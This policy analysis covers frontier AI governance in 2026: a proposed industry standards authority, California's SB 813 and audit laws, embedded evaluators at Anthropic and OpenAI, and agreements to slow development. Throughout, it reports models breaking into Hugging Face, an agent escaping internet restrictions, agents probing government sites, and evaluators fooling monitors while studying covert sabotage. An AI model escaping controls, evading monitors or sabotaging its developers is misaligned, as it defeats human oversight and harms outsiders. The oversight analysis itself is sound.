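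Investors don't always punish caution. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose by more than 10 per cent on 30 November, the day it disclosed that it would delay early training of a new model by at least six weeks. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, so the rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay.

Courts can turn industry practice into a legal duty. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and what other companies do is evidence of what is reasonable, but not conclusive evidence. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio that could have picked up the forecast, and few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time. An American appeals court still found the tugs' owner liable, because a whole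 industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

An AI developer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. A published standard would make a victim's case easier, because it shows that others knew about a precaution and thought it practical. This gives private bodies some influence even over companies that ignore them. The risk of liability, like the fines under SB 53, also gives companies a reason to keep their joint guidance vague.

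Courts are slow and act only after someone has suffered or expects harm, but they can do more than award damages. TLT reports that Florida, in a lawsuit over child safety, has asked a court to restrict OpenAI's development of future models.

### A standards authority run by companies

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing a report by The Information, adds that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027. The organisation would set standards for testing and incident reports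 and certify outside auditors.

The companies modelled the AI authority on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. But FINRA gets its power from federal law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it and approves most of its rules. Nobody has yet explained what the AI authority could do to a company that broke its standards, and if membership is voluntary, the company could leave.

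Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the White House drafted an order to create a public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed new rules. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies were therefore doing preparatory work that a great power had suggested, but without the legal force they had asked for.

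The authority's first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open models, though it could include them later if their models reached a capability threshold that the authority itself would set. The head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Some people close to the plan also worry that it could shut out competitors. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules.

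These critics have a good argument about membership, which the authority could largely answer by giving smaller developers and outside experts a vote. That would not solve the enforcement problem.

On 29 September the White House took a more active part through an accord with six companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They also agreed that each company's internal and external auditors should report to an independent committee of its board. The signatories include Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but this accord has no legal force either.

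### Ball's proposal

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposes a way to make companies want oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and each body would audit its developers once a year. In return, a certified developer could not be sued for damages when a customer misused its model to harm someone.

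Ball thinks ordinary lawsuits are a poor way to set rules for such misuse because juries without technical knowledge would write the first standards, the cases that happened to come up would determine what those standards covered, and victims would sue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not pay when a fraudster makes a call. But an AI model might help the fraudster plan the crime, which a telephone company does not do.

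A developer would lose the protection for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model. Ball gives the example of a model that escapes from a test environment and attacks outsiders, so OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. He also considers a weaker version in which protection ends above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million.

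The main objection is that private bodies would compete for customers by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax body's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients at once. Careful companies would therefore avoid bodies with careless clients.

This would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose there are six developers and the legal protection is worth $200 million a year to each. A strict body costs each client $10 million a year more than a lenient one. Each client of the lenient body has a 2 per cent chance each year of an accident that costs the body its licence. If a developer shares the body with *n* others, its expected loss from their accidents is

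$200 million × (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

With two others, this is about $8 million, so the developer stays. With three others, it is nearly $12 million, so a strict body is the better choice. The lenient body would therefore keep three of the six developers.

The calculation assumes that the commission always revokes the licence. If it does so only half the time, a developer that shares the body with the other five expects to lose just under $10 million, and all six can stay. The commission might well hesitate, because revoking the licence would punish careful companies along with the careless one. American prosecutors faced a similar problem with accounting firms. After they charged Arthur Andersen in 2002, it collapsed, leaving only four large firms. In 2005 they settled with KPMG instead of prosecuting it, partly because officials feared losing another.

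*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests a better remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, a random group of factories received auditors they had not chosen. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Ball's commission could assign developers to private bodies in the same way, although this would remove the competition he wants.

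Ball expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments do, and so make later international cooperation easier. But the authority in his plan comes from a government. That government need not be a great power, since he designed the plan so that an American state could adopt it.

### What California enacted

California's SB 813 was initially similar to Ball's proposal. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's source as Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper. An early version, summarised in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. According to a California Assembly committee, a later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems.

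The bill no longer contained the protection or the commission when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy differs from Ball's plan in several ways.

| | Ball's proposal | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| Who approves the private bodies? | A new commission | California's Government Operations Agency |
| What does a developer gain? | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | An audit that a court may consider as evidence |
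| How often are audits required? | Every year | Never |
| What happens if a body loses approval? | Its clients lose their legal protection | Its clients lose no legal protection, since they had none |

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations" and when they should lose that status. It must consider their expertise and conflicts of interest, and it must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An approved organisation may charge developers normal market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. Developers still choose their own auditor, so they can avoid one known to be strict. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

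In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under these standards will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, which is close to the rule in the tugboat case. A developer that passed an audit can cite it as evidence of care, and the victim can argue that the audit was not enough.

SB 813 therefore avoids the greatest risk in Ball's proposal, that a weak certificate would leave victims without compensation, but it also gives up the proposal's main incentive. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the law a first-in-the-nation framework, but developers have little reason to use it beyond reputation and a somewhat better defence in court. Insurers or large customers could give them a stronger reason by requiring an approved auditor. If the agency takes all the time it has, however, they will wait until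 at least 2029 for the first annual reports from approved organisations.

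## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Until state-approved auditors start work in California, a few small organisations that developers choose to let in do most of the outside checking of frontier AI. The best known is METR, the American nonprofit that proposed frontier safety policies in 2023. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as an employee. Both had signed agreements by mid-November, but Anthropic's came much closer to the promise than OpenAI's.

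Customers and regulators cannot punish a developer for breaking a norm if they never hear about it. For an unreleased AI model, most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, so someone has to go inside the company to check.

### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators get different degrees of access to a company's models. Those with the least can only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. Those with more can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, or test a version without safeguards. Those with the most can also examine the model's inner workings and the company's records of how it trained, used and monitored the model.

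METR had limited access to GPT-4 when it tested the model for dangerous abilities in early 2023, while still part of the Alignment Research Center. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the centre's warning that it would need to test the final version and train the model further itself before anyone could reliably judge the risks. METR also acknowledged that it had only informal pilot arrangements with developers.

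Tests before release can also miss what happens inside a company, where staff may use a model long before customers can. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents, which required more access than a customer has. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same.

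Evaluators also need the expertise to see how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. They need independence, so that the company cannot reward them for a more favorable verdict, and the right to publish. Anthropic lists these four requirements, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and defines independence as owning no part of the company and not depending on it for money or operations.

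An evaluator who has everything except the right to publish is a consultant, whose work may make the company safer but teaches its rivals, customers and regulators nothing. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is apt, because a company can show evaluators a lot and still leave the public with nothing to examine.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published an assessment of four companies at once, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. The assessment had five steps:

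1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR tested the models and combined the results with public evidence. It sorted the facts into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might.
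3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, and METR made minor edits, but they could not block it.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

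The last step improved on earlier contracts, under which METR had to submit some reports to companies for approval. METR also assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model, so it did not have to wait for a model release.

The procedure's main weakness was that a company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company withdrew after seeing its private report. A company with alarming results would have the most reason to withdraw, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is.

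METR admits that it held back in other ways to keep good relations with the companies. It disclosed redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Scorecards embarrass companies through comparison, so METR gave up much of the pressure its report could have applied. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

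### From a promise to a contract

On 12 September 2026, in an essay about slowing AI development, Dario Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". In a letter published that month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions, which were control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton.

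The companies then tried to keep more control than they had promised, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure could make evaluations worse. Staff are less likely to speak frankly when a colleague is listening, and so few people have the necessary skills that tying an evaluator to one company could leave another without a good one.

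Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. But Reuters had seen a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company also decides what is confidential, it can use such a clause much like a veto.

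Anthropic's position seems to have softened by 8 October. On 14 October METR proposed terms for all developers: private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Amodei's promise probably strengthened the evaluators' position, because a contract that gave Anthropic editorial control would have contradicted what he had said a month earlier.

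Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

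Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. But according to Clubic, the six are not allowed to share what they learn with the rest of METR, even with researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects the company's secrets, but it prevents the six from asking most of their colleagues to check their reasoning.

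Only METR got these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, but its partnership was still at an early stage in October, so Anthropic had fully kept its promise only to METR.

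### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and has tentatively agreed to test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro, while Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

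Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is in an awkward position when assessing a client that might still want to buy it.

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Apollo has published the most detailed terms. They differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways.

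| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits on access | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
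| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publishing | Free to publish, with no veto | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

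The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* describes the limits on Apollo's access. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's terms fall furthest short of "employee-like access" on communication. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

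Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but without independent proof it can't disclose what the engineer said.

Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him and two other employees who worked on safety. He was less hopeful, calling Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

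Altman promised what Anthropic gave METR, but OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is closer to Anthropic's middle tier. The agreement is still better than having no embedded assessors, and OpenAI's defence of its terms suggests that the company recognises a norm. But Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The Accord requires independent assessment without specifying how it should work. A great power's vague endorsement can therefore let a company replace its own promise with one that is easier to keep.

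### METR's November report on Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff had worked on this from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and interviews with researchers. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

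The report came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions but redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (in German) that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

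Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell which redactions serve safety and which protect the company's lead.

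This report is only limited evidence that Anthropic will let damaging findings stand. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and investors may like to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. The project also began before the embedded team's arrangement and was separate from it. A finding that Anthropic denied, or one that led it to cancel a release, would be a harder test.

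METR's findings may already have tested Anthropic's own policy. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that it would delay early training of a new model. The delay came soon after METR's report, but the timing does not show that the report caused it.

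The method of redaction developed over about a year. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work. This let METR compare the two, which readers of the public version could not do. The method works well when a redaction removes a detail, but less well when the company removes much of the evidence, as it did in November. Outsiders then have to trust the evaluator almost as much as they would otherwise have had to trust the company.

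### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google and Meta have let outsiders assess their unreleased models at least once, for METR's Frontier Risk Report. Both companies and xAI signed the White House Accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. Such evaluations need not involve placing anyone inside the company, and none of the three is publicly known to have an embedded evaluator with employee-level access. xAI has given METR access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model usage, but METR's list of published assessments includes no xAI model.

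In 2025, METR evaluated Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without the developers' involvement. It could do this because anyone can download the models. No company could redact the results or end METR's access. But METR could learn nothing this way about unreleased models, or about how DeepSeek and Alibaba use and monitor AI internally.

An American nonprofit is unlikely to be allowed to work inside either company. Beijing would probably object to foreigners reading a leading developer's internal records, just as Washington would object to Chinese evaluators at OpenAI. If Chinese companies adopt the norm, they will probably use Chinese evaluators, who would then have to persuade foreigners that they are independent of the state. By late November 2026, one company had adopted the strong form of the norm, and a second had adopted only a weaker form.

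### METR's independence

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR also refuses donations from the companies it evaluates and from their employees. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need the companies' money.

METR needs AI developers to give it access to their models, and they also supply the tokens it uses in its tests and research. By Anthropic's definition, an independent evaluator should not depend on the company operationally, but nobody can assess an unreleased model without its developer's cooperation. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

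The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates this drawback. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the data. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They also edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. Both nonprofits stood by their findings but admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future accidents had influenced what they wrote and cut.

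Such caution can be reasonable. If a harsh sentence in one report means no company calls an evaluator after the next accident, the public may know less. But the same reasoning would apply to every report, and companies would learn that they can get gentler treatment by seeming likely to withdraw.

Critics also object to METR's social ties. Its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and its staff include former Anthropic employees. Some of its funders are connected to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI and has many supporters among safety researchers. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

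These ties don't show that METR has softened a finding, and some are hard to avoid, because people learn to test frontier models mainly by working where companies build them. METR has also published unwelcome results, including an October 2026 report that one of its employees and one from Redwood had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system after three weeks of trying to defeat it. Still, people with similar training and friends may overlook the same dangers. The ties could also make METR's work easier to dismiss in Washington, where an evaluator without legal powers needs officials to take its findings seriously.

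Changing how evaluators are chosen would help more than changing who funds them. METR already operates without the companies' money, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who assesses them. If a neutral body assigned evaluators to companies, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment, evaluators would have much less reason to please a particular developer. The companies would have to give up that choice, which neither has offered to do.

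### Six people and the comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, who can spot dangerous decisions earlier than outsiders, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams with decades of established practice.

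Krell is right about the established practice but less clearly right about the numbers. In 2012 about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase, roughly one for every 4,000 of its 260,000 employees. Anthropic had about 5,600 staff on LinkedIn in July 2026, so METR's team has one evaluator for every 930. However, bank examiners could rely on standard accounts and on rules about what a sound bank looks like, while METR has to design many of its tests as it goes. The examiners at JPMorgan also did not prevent its London traders from losing about $6 billion in 2012.

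A small team can check only some of what it has permission to see. Suppose a company has 200 incident reports, three of which reveal a serious problem, and the evaluators have time to read 20. If they choose at random, the chance that they miss all three is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) ≈ 73 per cent.

If an employee tells the evaluators to look at one team's 40 reports, which include all three, and they read 20 of those, the chance of missing all three falls to about 12 per cent. This is why restrictions on talking to staff matter. A small team of evaluators may learn more from fewer documents and a well-informed employee who can speak freely than from unlimited documents alone.

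The larger difference from banking is legal power. Federal examiners can inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners, and it must pay fees to its regulator whatever they find. If they find a serious problem, the regulator can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop. METR has none of these powers and works under an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily.

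METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its findings. Regulators keep bank ratings and most examination findings secret, partly to avoid frightening depositors, but they can still act on those findings themselves. METR has to persuade others to act, so a redaction limits its influence more than it would limit a bank examiner's.

Legal power is not enough either, unless someone uses it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but the Federal Reserve had not forced the bank to fix them quickly. An AI company that gives evaluators excellent access could fail in the same way if nobody makes it respond to what they find.

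### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's S.B. 315 would give evaluators a stronger position by requiring an independent compliance audit every year from 2028. A developer can now refuse an evaluator's terms and go without an evaluation, but under S.B. 315 it would have to find another auditor. Auditors could then insist on interviewing staff or seeing certain records, though they would lose most of this advantage if a competitor accepted worse terms to win a client.

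A compliance audit is also narrower than METR's evaluations. The auditor checks whether a company has followed the rules that apply to it, including promises in its own safety framework where the law makes them binding, while METR assesses the danger from the company's models and how it uses them. A developer with a vague framework could easily pass its audit even if METR thought it was running a serious risk. Companies will therefore still need evaluators who can look beyond the framework, and the law does not guarantee those evaluators access.

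California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, which would let a customer or court see who claims to be qualified. Earlier drafts also let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. This should help outsiders who cannot judge an auditor's technical work. But neither AB 1405 nor SB 813, the California law on approved auditors, requires developers to hire an auditor, so a careful auditor with strict terms could be on the register and have no clients.

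Neither state has clearly solved the problem of retaliation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it probably doesn't protect outside evaluators, who are not employees. A partial remedy would be to adapt the American law under which a public company that dismisses its financial auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar rule for AI evaluators would end the unannounced exits that METR had to allow in its pilot, and would make it more embarrassing to replace an evaluator after a bad report.

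Congress could also override the state laws before the first Illinois audit. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would replace significant parts of state AI law. He considers the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. If Congress removed the Illinois duty without creating a federal one, developers could again decide whether to let evaluators in.

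## Agreements to slow down AI development

Outside evaluators can report whether a developer keeps its promises, but the developer decides what to promise. A promise to improve its models more slowly would put it at the greatest disadvantage. Testing a finished model for a few weeks only delays its sale, whereas slowing down alone lets rivals get ahead. Those rivals can then use their better models to design the next ones, so their lead may keep growing.

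A developer will therefore slow down only if it is confident enough that its rivals will too, and if it prefers a joint slowdown to pulling ahead while they wait. A developer that would rather pull ahead will do so even if it trusts its rivals, unless somebody rewards it for waiting or penalises it for racing. Mengesha also expects companies to resist costly limits unless they consider them fair, technically justified and consistent for all competitors.

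### Two precedents from biology

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

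The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and nobody has identified a laboratory that broke it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many of them depended on the same funders, and their leaders mostly knew one another. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow or risk losing their funding. The pause was also short and narrow, and nobody was yet selling products made with the technique.

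Asilomar shows that scientists can start a pause themselves, but a great power's research agency soon took over its enforcement. The rules also had little effect on secret work. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

Scientists had less success preventing the birth of children from edited embryos. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to attempt this until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several American scientists had known about his plans but not reported them publicly.

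Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, which suggests that the norm existed. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The scientists who wrote the norm could damage his reputation but had no power to imprison him.

Frontier AI is more like recombinant DNA in that few organisations can do the work, and those organisations need large data centres that are hard to hide. But AI developers don't share a funder that can cut them off, and they have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

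### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI slowed its AI development after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra. On 18 August, the company announced that it had stopped for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

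OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a new version of Astra that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during tests. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released later versions of Astra and Sol by 26 November.

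| Company and month | What it held back | How long | Trigger | Did a rival follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic paused some work after break-ins by its own models |
| OpenAI, August | Largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Hugging Face attack | None known |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks for the training | Followed break-ins by its own models | None known |
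| OpenAI, September | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | No announced end date; newer models came out by late November | Agents' misbehaviour | None known |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; version 6.2 came out by late November | Poor results in internal tests | None known |
| Anthropic, November | Early training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Amodei | None known |
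| Anthropic, disclosed in November | Use of new frontier models to research later ones | 14 days for each model | No incident, according to Amodei | None known |

A company that stops after its own accident may simply want to repair a fault and avoid lawsuits. Stronger evidence is needed to show that a shared norm made it stop, such as a company stopping because of a rival's accident or because it had promised in advance to do so. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had earlier proposed a scheme of this kind. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would pause and notify the others, which would pause related work too. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place. Under this scheme, OpenAI's break-in could have stopped similar work at Anthropic and Google even if their own models had behaved well.

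There were signs of wider caution in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to the caution flag in a motor race, which requires drivers to slow down and not overtake. But he pointed out that AI developers had not formally agreed to slow down, and a lull may just mean that several companies' next models are not ready.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a developer will slow down before an accident forces it to. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei calling the delay a proactive step to reach a higher standard of security. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's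 *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan.

The delay was a real but limited sacrifice. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei called the measures experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. Meanwhile, Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

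### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out his plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of badly behaved agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

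1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders can check any promise to slow down.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

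Holland & Knight give a checkpoint as an example of the second step. If a model can break into computer systems at a certain success rate, its developer must pass specified safety checks before developing it further. Developers might also agree to limit the computing power they use for training, or how far AI may improve AI.

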